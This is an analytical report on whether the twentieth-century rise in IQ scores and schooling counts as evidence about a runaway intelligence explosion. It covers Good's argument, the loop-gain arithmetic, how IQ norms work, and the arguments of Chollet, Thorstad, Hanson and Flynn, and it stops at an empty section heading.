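# Rising human intelligence and education as evidence about an intelligence explosion

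## The Flynn effect, mass schooling and the idea of an intelligence explosion

During the twentieth century, average scores on intelligence tests rose in almost every country where researchers tracked them. Psychologists call the rise the Flynn effect, after James Flynn, who documented it in the 1980s. Over the same decades, children stayed in school longer, and secondary and then higher education opened to people whose grandparents had left school early. An intelligence explosion is hypothetical runaway growth in intelligence that would happen if each more capable mind were better than the last at producing the next.

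Rising human intelligence bears on the idea of an intelligence explosion because people also work to raise human capability, through research, teaching and inventions that keep children healthy. In this report, *the improver* means whoever or whatever does that work. If a more able improver were much better at making its successors even more able, a century of rising scores and longer schooling should have set off some of the feedback that an explosion needs. Whether the rise in scores could have produced such feedback, and how much there was, depends on what the theory requires and what the tests measure.

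### Good's argument and its hidden condition

The statistician Irving John Good gave the argument its standard form in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any human being at every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is an intellectual activity, such a machine could design better machines than people can, and Good thought that an "intelligence explosion" would "unquestionably" follow. He wrote that the first ultraintelligent machine would be "the last invention that man need ever make", provided that it was docile enough to tell people how to keep it under control.

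Good had tried out the idea a few years before in *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence* (1962). He supposed that engineers might first build a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard, then one with that of a human baby at many times the cost, and then a baby Newton for a small percentage more. They would educate this last machine, teach it how it was constructed, and ask it to design a larger and more economical one. He used "explosive" to mean progress far faster than in any science before. He guessed the date would be 1978.

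In the 1962 essay, Good thought it "odds on" that machine intelligence had no ceiling. If it did have one, he wrote, the main hope of explosive development would lie with "specially bred men and women", who might then find a way through the ceiling for machines. So the founder of the idea of an intelligence explosion plainly regarded cleverer humans as a possible route to one, and nothing in the logic of his argument confines it to machines. Test scores rose without any such breeding.

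The argument is weak at the step from "better" to "explosion". Suppose the first machine designs a successor 10 units more capable than itself, the successor manages an improvement of 5, the next 2.5, and so on. Every machine designs a better one, as Good required, but the series never gets more than 20 units above its starting point. For an explosion, each improvement has to make the next at least as easy. The philosopher David Chalmers stated this as the "proportionality thesis": within some class of systems, a given increase in intelligence yields an equal increase in the intelligence of the systems they can design. *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (Yudkowsky, 2013) quotes the thesis and treats it as the quantitative question that Good left open.

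Yudkowsky also distinguishes an intelligence explosion from a general economic speedup, which matters for interpreting the human record. The economist Robin Hanson has modelled an economy in which computers run emulations of human brains. Its output doubles within months, even though none of the minds in it are smarter than existing humans. Growth can accelerate because workers become more numerous or cheaper, without anyone becoming smarter.

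### Loop gain

The condition in Good's argument becomes easier to handle as a number. *Loop gain* is the extra ability that one extra unit of ability in this generation causes in the next. Suppose a country starts adding iodine to its salt, and suppose (the figure is only for easy arithmetic) that this is worth 5 IQ points to every child born from then on. The first generation ends up 5 points above the old average. If the loop gain is 0.2, those 5 points make its members slightly better parents, teachers and researchers, and their children gain 1 point from that, on top of the 5 from the salt. The children stand at 6. The grandchildren get 5 + 0.2 × 6 = 6.2, the generation after them 6.24, and the sequence closes in on

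$$\frac{5}{1-0.2} = 6.25.$$

With a permanent push $P$ and a loop gain $g$ below 1, the total gain approaches $P/(1-g)$. When $g$ is 1 or more, the total has no limit and keeps growing for as long as the loop holds. The push in the example acts on every generation. With the same loop gain of 0.2, a single boost of 5 points to one generation would fade to 1 point in the next and 0.2 in the one after.

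| Loop gain | 1st generation | 2nd | 3rd | 4th | 10th | Final level |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 5 | 6 | 6.2 | 6.24 | 6.25 | 6.25 |
| 0.9 | 5 | 9.5 | 13.6 | 17.2 | 32.6 | 50 |
| 1.0 | 5 | 10 | 15 | 20 | 50 | none |
| 1.1 | 5 | 10.5 | 16.6 | 23.2 | 79.7 | none |

A century holds about four human generations. Over that time, loop gains of 0.9 and 1.1 give totals only 6 points apart, although the total eventually levels off at 0.9 and never does at 1.1. The size of a rise in scores is therefore a poor guide to the loop gain behind it, unless the size of the outside push is also known. A large push with no feedback can produce the same rise over a century as a small push with strong feedback.

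Yudkowsky illustrates the same threshold with the first man-made nuclear chain reaction, at the University of Chicago in December 1942, though he warns that he is not arguing by analogy. The physicists used $k$ for the average number of new neutrons that each neutron produced by causing fissions. Each time Enrico Fermi's team drew a neutron-absorbing rod out another six inches, the neutron level rose and then levelled off, because $k$ was still below 1. After one more pull, of twelve inches, $k$ reached 1.0006, and the neutron level doubled every two minutes until the team shut the pile down 28 minutes later.

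The reaction in the pile took two minutes to double, which is slow for a nuclear reaction, because it depended on the roughly 0.6% of neutrons that came late, from the decay of short-lived fission products. Without them it would have died away. If the prompt neutrons, which fission releases immediately, had given a $k$ of 1.0006 on their own, the level would have doubled every tenth of a second. The second quantity that matters is *generation time*, the time needed to go once round a feedback loop. Loop gain determines whether growth levels off, but the longer the generation time, the longer it takes to find out. For gains that pass through the upbringing of children, one round takes some 25 to 30 years.

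### What an IQ score is

Alfred Binet and Théodore Simon published the first widely used intelligence test in France in 1905, to identify children who needed special education. *One Century of Global IQ Gains* (Pietschnig and Voracek, 2015) explains how the modern scale is set. A test's publisher gives the test to a large representative sample of the population, then sets the sample's average raw score to 100 and its standard deviation (the usual measure of spread) to 15 points. Roughly two thirds of the sample then score between 85 and 115. A later test-taker's score shows where they would have stood in that sample. The scale has no natural zero, so a person with an IQ of 120 is not 20% more intelligent than a person with an IQ of 100.

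The average IQ of a population is therefore 100 by construction each time the publisher draws up new norms, however many more questions people now answer correctly. Publishers do this every 10 to 15 years. *Wait, Where's the Flynn Effect on the WAIS-5?* (Winter, Trudel and Kaufman, 2024) describes how the norms become outdated in between, so people tested against them get scores that are too high. The fourth edition of the Wechsler Adult Intelligence Scale, the most popular family of tests, took its norms from Americans tested in 2007 and 2008. By the time the fifth edition replaced it in August 2024, the usual correction implied that scores on the fourth edition were about 5 points too high. In the United States, inflated scores can decide whether someone is executed. The Supreme Court barred the execution of people with intellectual disabilities in 2002, and a diagnosis usually requires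 a score around 70 or below. The diagnostic guidelines call for subtracting 0.3 points for every year since the publisher collected the norms.

A full-scale IQ score combines several subtests. In the newest Wechsler adult test, these include defining words, finding what two things have in common, arranging blocks to match a pattern and copying symbols quickly. People who do well on one subtest tend to do well on the others. Psychologists summarise this tendency with a statistical factor called *g*, for general cognitive ability, which they extract from the correlations between subtests. Some subtests correlate strongly with *g* and others weakly. Because *g* comes from comparing people with one another, a rise in every subtest's average from one generation to the next does not show how much of that rise is a rise in *g*.

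The subtests can also be classified as fluid or crystallised. A fluid test poses problems that need almost no prior knowledge, such as continuing the series 2, 4, 6, 8. A crystallised test draws on what the person has learnt, such as vocabulary or the capital of a country.

### How large the rise was

Renorming hides the rise in scores, so researchers measure it in two ways. One is to give the same test to successive cohorts, such as people born in 1940 and 1970, and compare their raw scores or their scores against the same norms. This comparison is unreliable if the samples differ in some way other than birth date. The other is to give the same people an old and a new edition of a test. If a group averages 100 on the new edition and 105 on a predecessor normed 16 years earlier, the population gained about 5 points in those 16 years. Changes to the test's content between editions can distort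 this estimate.

Giangrande, Womack and colleagues (2026), in *To g or Not to g?*, used both methods on the same children. They studied 1,187 twins in and around Louisville, Kentucky, who were tested between the ages of 7 and 15 from 1957 to 1999 on three successive editions of the Wechsler children's test. Later-born children outscored earlier-born ones by 3.05 points a decade on full-scale IQ. Scores fell with each move to a newer edition, as expected if the old norms had become too easy. The sample was about 90% White, a higher share than in Louisville itself, so the figure does not represent the whole country. Still, the two methods have different weaknesses and both point to a rise, which is good evidence that the rise is not an artifact of either one.

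Three points a decade is also close to what Flynn first reported. In 1984 he combined 73 studies with about 7,500 participants aged 2 to 48 and calculated that White Americans had gained 14 points between 1932 and 1978, at a roughly even 0.3 points a year. Later syntheses vary around that number. A pooled analysis of 285 comparisons of tests with different norms, made since 1951 and covering some 14,000 people, gives 2.31 points a decade. Winter and colleagues cite this figure alongside the customary 3.

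Pietschnig and Voracek conducted the widest survey of the century's IQ gains, covering 271 independent samples from 31 countries and nearly four million people. Between 1909 and 2013, full-scale IQ rose by 0.28 points a year, or about two standard deviations in total. Taken at face value, this would put the average person of 1909 at around 70 on 2013 norms, which is the border of intellectual disability today. Few people who have read letters or newspapers from 1909 would believe that, which is one reason psychologists still argue over what the tests measured.

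Fluid scores rose by 0.41 points a year, scores on spatial tests, which ask people to rotate objects in their heads, by 0.30, and crystallised scores by 0.21. The tests that depend least on school knowledge thus showed the largest gains, during a century in which schooling expanded. The Louisville data fit this pattern less clearly. Giangrande and colleagues mostly found larger gains on the more fluid subtests when they compared editions, but when they compared cohorts, verbal scores rose by 3.12 points a decade and the more fluid "performance" scores by 2.93, a difference well within the margin of error.

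The rise was not steady. Pietschnig and Voracek estimate that full-scale IQ rose by 0.8 points a decade at the start of the century, 7.2 in the 1920s and early 1930s, 2.1 from 1935 to 1947, and 3.0 from then until 1976. Gains have since slowed, and in several rich countries scores have levelled off or fallen. Rates differed as much between countries as between decades. Children in rural Kenya gained about 1.8 points a *year* between 1984 and 1998, which would match the whole American gain of 1932 to 1978 in eight years. Even so, 90% of the full-scale changes in the collection were positive.

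*Domain-specific patterns of the Flynn effect*, a newer synthesis from the University of Vienna, extends the data to 2025 and splits them much more finely, into more than 30 broad and narrow abilities. Yearly changes in the narrow abilities range from a loss of 0.11 points to a gain of 0.30. According to its summary, the tests often lack *measurement invariance*, the property that a test relates to the underlying ability in the same way in both groups being compared. Without it, a point gained between 1950 and 1980 may not represent the same difference in ability as a point between two people tested in 1980. The averages above are therefore well established as facts about test performance, but less so as facts about ability.

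### A century of schooling

Schooling could contribute to the feedback loop in two ways. It may make individuals more able, and it also determines how many able people go on to work in research or engineering. In 1900 most Americans left school without attending high school, and universities in every country taught a small minority. By 2000 most young Americans finished high school, and most of those who did went on to some form of college. Much of Asia, Africa and Latin America followed later. Secondary schools there reached large numbers only in the second half of the twentieth century, and universities later still. Education also began at younger ages. Pietschnig and Voracek mention an American programme that enrolled infants at an average age of 4.4 months.

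Years of schooling are a crude measure of education because they count time enrolled. A year in a rural American school in 1900, with its short term and patchy attendance, included far less teaching than a year in 2000. Expanding education also changes who is in the classroom, so students' average scores can fall even while the whole population's scores rise. American scores on the Scholastic Aptitude Test, which colleges use in admissions, fell during years when IQ scores were rising. Pietschnig and Voracek think a likely explanation is that the test had once drawn mostly stronger pupils, and many more young people from all educational backgrounds were now taking it.

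## The case that humanity has already run the experiment

Some sceptics think the century of rising scores and longer schooling goes a long way towards answering the question that Good left open. People set out to make other people more capable, and by most measures they succeeded. The more capable generations carried on the same work, and still nothing ran away. The argument has five steps:

1. During the twentieth century the improver became more able: people scored higher on tests, stayed longer in school and had better tools.
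2. The improver's ability is an input to further improvement, because abler people research, teach and invent better.
3. If extra ability had high returns, improvement would have sped up as ability rose.
4. Improvement did not speed up.
5. So the returns to raising the improver's ability are modest, and too low to sustain an explosion.

The argument is valid, so anyone who rejects the conclusion has to reject a premise. It also starts from something that happened, whereas Good's argument started from a thought experiment.

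The AI researcher François Chollet and the philosopher David Thorstad have pressed the argument hardest, and they argue from science, technology or civilisation as a whole rather than from IQ. The narrower version, about test scores, appears mostly in old mailing lists and comment threads. Robin Hanson stated it most fully.

### Chollet: the loop already runs through civilisation

Chollet, who created the Keras deep-learning software, set out his case in a 2017 essay called "The impossibility of intelligence explosion". Yudkowsky's rebuttal, published as MIRI's *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017), quotes the essay at length. (MIRI is the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, where Yudkowsky works.)

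Chollet argues that human problem-solving ability lies mostly outside the brain, in books, mathematics, computers and institutions. People use these tools to make better ones, so "the recursive loop has been in action for a long time", and he expects better brains to change it no more than earlier aids to thinking did. He thinks no individual can design a mind greater than their own, but that billions of people building on one another's work may eventually do so. He expects the resulting machines to join the same slow collective effort.

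Chollet also thinks self-improving systems are common. Better manufacturing robots can make better robots, a larger empire has greater means to expand, and money earns more money. He argues that such systems do not explode, because the parts that fail to improve become bottlenecks and because growth provokes reactions against it. For instance, scientists need longer training as knowledge accumulates, and each ends up working on a narrower field.

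Science is his main example of a self-improving system, and he thinks it progresses at a roughly constant pace. He judges that physics advanced about as much between 1950 and 2000 as between 1900 and 1950, that mathematics moves no faster than it did in 1920, and that medicine has improved linearly by almost every measure for decades. The comparisons for physics and mathematics are his own impressions, and others could judge those periods differently.

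Chollet's version fits awkwardly with the idea that the twentieth century tested the returns to human ability. He treats longer training as a burden created by progress, whereas in the numbered argument it is a gain in the improver's ability. Both can be true of the same years in school. A physicist who studies until 30 knows more than a predecessor who started work at 22, but may only have caught up with a field that has advanced. Chollet also says that brains "were never a significant bottleneck" in designing AI. If he is right, the rise in IQ was a poor test of an intelligence explosion, because a lack of intelligence was not holding progress back.

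### A model of linear progress

Chollet had made a mathematical argument for linear progress five years earlier, in *The Singularity is not coming* (2012). He wanted to explain why understanding seemed to advance steadily even though the number of scientists had doubled about every 50 years from 1500 to 1900 and then grown about tenfold in 50 years. He argued that discoveries get harder at a rate that cancels the growth in effort.

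Chollet imagined a new field containing 100 possible discoveries. Each has an impact and a required effort, both drawn at random between 0 and 100. Researchers enter the field one after another. Each has 100 points of effort to use over a career and picks the remaining discoveries that give the most total impact for that effort. Over 100 runs, the first researcher collected an average of 801 points of impact, the second 310 and the third 246. Chollet read this as an exponential fall and concluded that an exponentially growing workforce would produce linear progress.

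His numbers do not support that step. A hand calculation shows why. Researchers who want the most impact take the discoveries with the highest ratio of impact to effort. Suppose they have made every discovery whose ratio is above some level $r$, with $r$ at least 1. On average they have then spent $E = 10{,}000/(6r^2)$ points of effort and gained $I = 10{,}000/(3r)$ points of impact. Eliminating $r$ gives

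$$I = \frac{100}{3}\sqrt{6E} \approx 82\sqrt{E}.$$

This formula predicts 816, 338 and 260 points for the first three researchers, close to Chollet's averages. Total impact therefore grows with the square root of total effort. An exponentially growing workforce would make linear progress only if each doubling of total effort added the same amount of impact. But in Chollet's simulation, going from one researcher to two multiplies total impact by 1.4, and so does going from two to four. So with an exponentially growing workforce, impact would grow exponentially at half the workforce's growth rate until about two thirds of the field's impact was used up. It would then level off as the rest ran out.

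Linear progress may still be a fair description of science, but Chollet's simulation does not produce it. He chose uniform random distributions because he had no data, and told readers to treat the model as something they had read on a random blog. He later added a note to the essay citing a 2018 article by Patrick Collison and Michael Nielsen as the missing data.

Chollet then applied the idea to a machine that researches AI and rewrites itself with what it finds. The machine's speed is proportional to its total knowledge, but each discovery is worth a fixed fraction of the one before. If the first is worth 8 units, the next 4 and the next 2, the total never reaches 16. The machine's speed levels off while its discoveries keep shrinking, so its progress falls towards zero. He allowed that progress could look exponential at first if there were enough big discoveries to make, and that exponentially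 growing computing resources could keep it linear.

Chollet's stagnation result follows from assuming that each discovery is worth a fixed fraction of the last, which is the same as assuming a loop gain below 1. The square-root rule from his first model gives a different result. The machine's speed rises with its total knowledge while the value of each unit of effort falls in the same proportion, so the machine improves at a constant rate until the pool runs low. Whether the machine stagnates, improves steadily or explodes depends on how fast discoveries get harder, and Chollet had no measurement of that.

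His results also require a finite pool of discoveries. He anticipated the objection that an invention such as the transistor opens a new field. He replied that the pool of possible paradigm shifts is also finite and applied the same model to them, which repeats the assumption for paradigm shifts. He conceded that progress would be proportional to effort if the pool were infinite.

### Thorstad: diminishing returns and bottlenecks

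Thorstad (2024), in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, makes a more careful case. He grants that machines could match human intelligence and disputes only the claim that growth would then keep accelerating. He first shows how strong that claim is. Intelligence growing by 2% a year would take almost 350 years to rise a thousandfold. In a model that the philosopher Nick Bostrom uses, it doubles in 7.5 months, rises a thousandfold within 17.9 months and approaches infinity at 18. Thorstad thinks that anyone who predicts such growth needs strong evidence for it. If he is right, a sceptic only has to show that nobody has established that returns are high, and does not have to prove that they are low.

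Thorstad compares research to fishing in a pond that is never restocked. The easy fish are caught first, and the rest are harder to catch. In the 1950s, American regulators approved more than 40 new drugs for every billion dollars of research spending, adjusted for inflation, but by the 2000s they approved fewer than one. He argues that this "fishing-out" comes from the problems and not from the people or machines working on them, so smarter researchers do not escape it. That would explain how test scores could rise for a century without discovery speeding up. But better researchers can still discover more from the same set of problems, and the analogy leaves open whether their skill can grow faster than discoveries become harder to make.

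His argument about bottlenecks is arithmetical. If engineers can speed up nine tenths of an algorithm without limit, but not the remaining tenth, the algorithm can never run more than ten times faster. The same arithmetic applies to research projects. If thinking takes half of a project's time, and building equipment and waiting for results take the other half, even infinitely fast thinkers could only double its speed.

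Thorstad also cites Neil Thompson and colleagues' survey of five uses of computers: chess, Go, protein folding, weather prediction and oil reservoir modelling. In each, computing power grew exponentially while performance improved only linearly. He notes that if intelligence rose in proportion to hardware, computers would have become 33 million times more intelligent between 1972 and 2022.

To support the proportionality thesis, Chalmers compared Alan Turing with an average person, arguing that a small difference between the designers made the difference between a computer and nothing of importance. Thorstad objects that this confuses intelligence with the ability to design intelligent systems, since many of Turing's contemporaries were more intelligent than he was and could not have done what he did. This objection also weakens the sceptical argument, because if intelligence and design ability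 can differ this much, a rise in average intelligence may not have raised the ability that an explosion depends on. The lack of acceleration would then be little evidence about the returns to that ability.

### From civilisation to IQ scores

The narrower argument took shape when Finney, Hanson and colleagues (1998) debated the writer Vernor Vinge's idea of a technological singularity on an email list. Yudkowsky had written that computers doubled in speed every two years when "constant, unenhanced minds" did the research. If computers did the research themselves, he reasoned, the next doubling would take one year, the one after that six months, and speed would soon go to infinity. He said in the debate that he meant this as an illustration of feedback, not a technical argument. Hanson replied that if research speed depended on the amount of thinking available, it should already have responded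 to the growth in the number of thinkers. The world's population had tripled since 1930, but computers' doubling times had not shortened to match. He believed the same was true of the number of hardware engineers, but he had no figures and asked the list for them.

Another participant, Damien Sullivan, denied that the engineers' minds had ever been constant or unenhanced. Engineers used each generation of chips to lay out and simulate the next, and he counted even paper as an important enhancement because it stores what a designer cannot hold in mind. He expected this loop to keep growing exponentially but saw no reason for it to explode. In the same dispute, Hanson extended the point to the Flynn effect. He said that IQ scores had risen dramatically but at a steady rate, and that design tasks had become harder as engineers became smarter.

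Two years later Hanson (2000), in *Re: Intelligence increase*, tried to use the Flynn effect to make a forecast. Another member of the list had said that nobody knew whether making minds smarter would get easier or harder along the way. Hanson replied that the century-long rise in human IQ provided data on this. The rise looked linear to him, but he estimated that if it was exponential, it was about 3% a year. He related it to the growth of humanity's total "compute cycles", for which he used either population (growing 1.5% a year) or world output (4%). If computers, doubling in number and speed every two years, came to do most of the world's thinking, he estimated that IQ would double every 1.4 or every 4 years. He wrote that this would be a dramatic speed-up, but far short of minds becoming superhuman overnight in one laboratory.

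The forecast depends on a figure that looks ten times too high, since three points a decade on a base of 100 is 0.3% a year. With that correction, Hanson's method gives doubling times of roughly 10 and 27 years. Even the corrected figures mean little, because percentage growth on the IQ scale depends on an arbitrary starting point. His observation that the rise looked linear avoids this problem, and it is the part of the post that supports the sceptical argument. When another member doubted that the Flynn effect could predict anything about machines, Hanson answered that the speed and nature of learning would not differ much between people and AIs. He expected a machine redesigning its own code to make few large gains after the easy improvements.

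Others have used the same facts to argue that the explosion is already happening. The physicist David Deutsch saw no reason to single out AI as a technology, because "we already have billions of humans". lukeprog (2011) quoted him in the LessWrong post *Criticisms of intelligence explosion* and replied that digital minds would differ in speed, ease of copying and ability to coordinate. In the comments, one reader claimed that an intelligence explosion had been in progress for a long time. Another pointed out that the Flynn effect seemed to have stopped in well-off populations. The first replied that by "effective intelligence" he mostly meant people together with their computers. He had moved from the narrow claim to the broad one, which needs different evidence.

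If the improver is civilisation as a whole, hardly anyone would deny that it has become more able. The sceptic needs three further premises if the improver is the individual person. First, higher test scores must reflect greater ability, not just familiarity with the kind of puzzle that tests contain. Second, the gains must have reached the small minority who do research, because a rise concentrated among low scorers would change research little. Third, an extra year of schooling must make a person better at improving things, which Chollet's remarks on training give some reason to doubt. But treating individuals as the improvers tests something much closer to Good's idea, in which a better mind produces the next one.

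### Where the argument could fail

Whether improvement sped up depends on what one measures and over what period. Yudkowsky replied to Chollet that a glance at world output refutes linear progress. *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?* (Davidson 2021) reports that world output has accelerated enormously over the last 10,000 years, but that output per person in the most advanced economies has grown at a constant rate for 150 years. A constant percentage rate is exponential growth, so Chollet's claim of linear progress is too strong for economic output. But the sceptic only has to show that growth did not speed up, and its rate in those economies stayed constant throughout the period of rising test scores.

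It is harder to know what the rate of progress would have been without the rise in ability. Slate Star Codex's *1960* (2019) explains that for most of history, more people produced more technology, which in turn supported more people. In 1960 the scientist Heinz von Foerster showed that population had been following a curve that would reach infinity in a finite time. Thorstad puts that date at no later than 2026, and uses the curve as a warning against extrapolating rapid growth. Population left the curve from 1961, as couples began having fewer children than they could feed. So one source of acceleration failed while scores were still rising, which could have hidden a boost from abler minds. This is a weak defence of high returns, however, because the number of scientists was growing far faster than the population. If more and abler researchers were pushing progress forward, it was more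 probably the growing difficulty of the problems that held the rate constant.

Returns might also have been high without visible acceleration, since loop gains just above and just below 1 are hard to tell apart within a century. The record can rule out much stronger feedback. If each generation received an outside push worth 2 points and the loop gain were 2, the total gain would reach 2, 6, 14 and then 30 points over four generations. Thirty points is about what Pietschnig and Voracek found for the whole century, but more than half of it would have come in the last generation, whereas actual gains slowed or stopped in several rich countries. The premise that high returns would have shown as acceleration is therefore reliable only for loop gains far above 1.

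The conclusion also covers only a limited range of ability. Thorstad faults Chalmers for arguing from one point on a curve, and says that growth at a single moment doesn't show how growth will proceed over many rounds of self-improvement. By the same standard, a century of human gains covers only one stretch of the curve. Thirty IQ points, even if they were all real gains in ability, are within the range found among people in the same classroom. Proponents of an explosion have in mind machines that, by Chalmers's description, would be as far beyond the most intelligent human as that person is beyond a mouse.

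## The case that test scores rose but intelligence did not

The sceptical argument assumes that people became more able during the twentieth century, and some psychologists reject that assumption where it rests on test scores. They accept that young people in 1980 solved many more test problems than young people in 1930 could have, but they think the improvement went little further than the kinds of problem in the tests. If they are right, the twentieth century was a poor trial of whether better minds make still better ones, because minds hardly improved. The case for this view began with Flynn, who could not believe what his own results implied.

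### The missing Dutch renaissance

In *Solving the IQ Puzzle* (2007), Flynn recalls learning from a letter in November 1984 that Dutch men's IQ scores had risen enormously in a single generation. The scores came from the Dutch army, which tested nearly every young man. The average rose by about 20 IQ points between 1952 and 1982. The army used a version of Raven's Progressive Matrices, a test in which people work out the rule behind a pattern of abstract shapes and choose the piece that continues it.

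Flynn writes in *Searching for Justice* (1999) that such results staggered both him and the psychologist Arthur Jensen, the leading defender of the theory of *g*. Both had expected almost no gains on tests like Raven's, because such tests require no vocabulary or school knowledge. Jensen also regarded Raven's as close to a pure measure of *g*. But Flynn found the largest gains on these tests when he collected data from 14 nations.

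In *Massive IQ Gains in 14 Nations* (1987), Flynn worked out what a 20-point gain should mean at the top of the scale. On the 1952 norms, a score of 150 is 3.33 standard deviations above the average of 100, and a normal curve puts 0.04% of people above it. Dutch conscripts in 1982 averaged 120 on the same norms, so 150 was only two standard deviations above their average, which puts 2.27% of them above it. From this more than fiftyfold increase, Flynn estimated that the Netherlands now had 300,000 potential geniuses, which he thought should produce a cultural renaissance too great to miss.

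James Flynn looked through the press for signs of a cultural renaissance and found none. The Netherlands was also granting patents at only 60–65% of its 1960s rate. He concluded that IQ tests measure something with only a weak causal link to intelligence, not intelligence itself.

The argument is much weaker than it looks, because the new generation had had little time to achieve anything. The conscripts of 1982 were about 21 in 1985, and few people that age have made discoveries or hold patents. The figure of 300,000 is also far too high. It appears to be 2.27% of the whole Dutch population, then about 14 million, although only the youngest adults had scored at the 1982 level. If the average rose evenly over the 30 years, about 0.6% of Dutch people aged 18 to 48 in 1982 would have been above the 150 mark, or roughly 40,000 people, about three quarters of them aged 28 or younger. Among those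 aged 38 to 48, who were old enough to be running laboratories, the share would have been 0.1%. That is a little more than double the 1952 share, which is much easier to miss than a fiftyfold rise.

The patent figures have a different fault, which is that they count only patents granted by the Dutch office. The European Patent Office began accepting applications in 1978, with the Netherlands as a member from the start, and firms could then protect an invention there with a European patent instead. Dutch grants would therefore have tended to fall in the 1980s even if Dutch inventors had been as productive as ever. National offices also grant patents to foreign companies, so the count was never a clean measure of Dutch inventiveness. Comparing the 1960s with the 1980s doesn't show whether grants were already declining before 1978, so it can't establish how much of the fall the new office explains.

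Flynn's argument still has some force because the effect he predicted was so large. The conscripts of 1982 turned 40 around 2004, and nobody seems to have noticed a fiftyfold increase in the share of geniuses in the Netherlands that decade. This is a reason to doubt that all 20 points were gains in the sort of ability that produces genius. It is only weak evidence that none of them were, because a true gain of 3 points would have raised the share of people with IQs above 150 from 0.04% to 0.09%, which the press could easily have overlooked.

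### Howard's search for signs of rising ability

The psychologist Robert Howard looked for the real-world effects that Flynn had missed. In *Preliminary Real-World Evidence That Average Human Intelligence Really Is Rising* (1999) and *Searching the Real World for Signs of Rising Population Intelligence* (2001), he noted that the best chess players were getting younger and that the numbers of patents and scientific journal articles were growing. He took these trends as signs that the rise in ability was real.

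Chess is the most interesting of Howard's indicators because its rules stayed the same while test scores rose. If each generation were more able than the last, its best players should overtake their elders sooner, so the age of top players should fall. But that age would also fall if children started earlier, had better coaches and had more recorded games to study. It would fall too if more young people took up the game seriously, since a larger pool usually has a stronger best player. Chess is therefore consistent with a rise in ability but is only weak evidence for one.

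The counts of patents and articles are weaker evidence. More people went into research, so both counts would have grown even if researchers were no more capable than before. Scientists also publish more when their careers depend on it, and companies patent more when the law makes patents more valuable. To show that researchers had become more capable, Howard would have needed output per researcher and some way of judging whether the average article or patent was worth as much as before. Flynn and Howard drew opposite conclusions from patents, which is a good reason to distrust raw counts on either side.

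By 1999 Flynn preferred to argue from everyday life rather than from patents. He imagined a Dutch teacher with an IQ of 110 who taught for 30 years. If the test gains were gains in intelligence, she would have been brighter than 75% of her senior students in 1952. By 1967 her students would have been her equals, and by 1982 75% of them would have been brighter than she was. Flynn doubted that any Dutch teacher had had such a career. He also asked whether almost 40% of Dutch men in 1952 had really lacked the capacity to understand football, as the same reasoning implied.

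Flynn found an even stranger result in British data from people of all ages who took Raven's in 1942 and 1992. The bottom 90% of those born in 1877 scored within the range of the bottom 5% of those born in 1967. He conceded that comparing people by year of birth exaggerates the gains, because scores on Raven's decline in old age. But he thought any fair reading would still put at least 70% of late nineteenth-century Britons below an IQ of 75 on the 1967 norms.

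These examples are persuasive evidence that a point gained between generations does not mean the same as a point of difference between two people today, but they are much weaker evidence that nothing real improved. Teachers judge students largely by their conversation and schoolwork. Both depend heavily on vocabulary and knowledge, which hardly changed.

### Flynn's later view

Flynn changed his mind when he examined the parts of the tests separately instead of looking for a single rise in intelligence. His Cambridge lecture, *Beyond the Flynn Effect*, gives American children's gains on the ten main subtests of the Wechsler children's scale between 1947 and 2002. Full-scale IQ rose by almost 18 points, but the gains varied enormously between subtests.

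| Subtest | What the child does | Gain in IQ points |
|---|---|---|
| Similarities | says what two things have in common | 24 |
| Picture Arrangement | puts pictures in order to tell a story | 22 (partly estimated) |
| Coding | copies symbols quickly | 18 |
| Object Assembly | builds an object from its pieces | 17 (partly estimated) |
| Block Design | arranges blocks to match a pattern | 16 |
| Picture Completion | finds what is missing from a picture | 12 |
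| Comprehension | explains everyday rules and situations | 11 |
| Vocabulary | defines words | 4 |
| Arithmetic | solves spoken number problems | 2 |
| Information | answers general knowledge questions | 2 |

Flynn attributes the pattern to the spread of scientific habits of thought. Asked what dogs and rabbits have in common, a boy in 1900 would have said that you use dogs to hunt rabbits, while a boy in 2007 would say that both are mammals. The test gives full marks for the second answer and none for the first, though the first was more useful to someone who hunted. People also became used to applying logic to things they could not see or handle, which is almost all that Raven's requires. Everyday words and facts had no connection with science, so scores on Vocabulary and Information barely moved.

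He uses athletics to explain how *g* can exist even though the skills behind it improve at different rates. At any one time, people who are good at sprinting tend to be good at the high jump, and a statistician could extract a general athletic factor from the results of a decathlon. Suppose young people then become obsessed with sprinting. Sprint times improve, high jump results stay the same, and a new analysis finds much the same general factor, because the best athletes still do better than average at both. The correlation between events at one time does not predict whether results in them will improve together.

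On this account, people in 1900 had minds "anchored in everyday reality", and it is a mistake to call most of them intellectually disabled. Flynn's evidence from later decades fits this. Between 1984 and the time he wrote, American children made no gains in communication or social skills on a standard scale of everyday competence, although IQ scores were rising. He holds that people have become much better at solving unfamiliar problems on the spot since 1900, but not more intelligent in any general sense.

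Flynn also argues that people had not merely become used to taking tests. Practice adds a few points at first and much less after that. American gains began before testing was common, continued steadily for some 70 years and persisted after testing had become unpopular. Dutch gains grew larger from decade to decade. This is strong evidence against the claim that familiarity with tests explains the whole rise. People may still have become more familiar with puzzles, diagrams and abstract categories in general, but Flynn counts that as a real skill.

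The subtests that barely rose may matter as much for research as those that rose sharply. Between 1973 and 2000, American children aged about 9 to 13 gained almost 7 IQ points in mathematics, but students in their last year of school showed no gain. Flynn hypothesizes that children learned to calculate earlier but did not learn to reason better mathematically. British schoolchildren's scores on tasks that test their grasp of volume and heaviness fell by 0.8 standard deviations between 1975 and 2003. The gains largely missed mathematical reasoning, which may be a large part of what scientists and engineers need.

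The economist Bryan Caplan takes a gloomier view in a 2017 post on Econlib. He is undecided about what the gains mean, but the best thinkers of the seventeenth, eighteenth and nineteenth centuries seem to him about as clever as the best of the twentieth. He thinks the twentieth century should have had the advantage, because it had a much larger population to draw on, could build on earlier work and gave women more chance to take part. If people had become much more intelligent, he would expect the best modern minds to surpass Hume and Gauss.

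Caplan admits that this rests on his personal impression, and his readers challenged it. One asked which of Gauss's writings he had read. Another recalled finding errors in the famous philosophers while still at school, and struggling to follow philosophers of the twentieth century. Several thought that modern thinkers seem less impressive because their predecessors had already made the easy discoveries. Caplan also compares only the greatest thinkers, and average ability could have risen substantially without any change at the top. His post is a reason to doubt that the gains produced greater geniuses, but it has little bearing on whether the ordinary researcher of 1990 reasoned better than the ordinary researcher of 1930.

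### What measurement invariance requires

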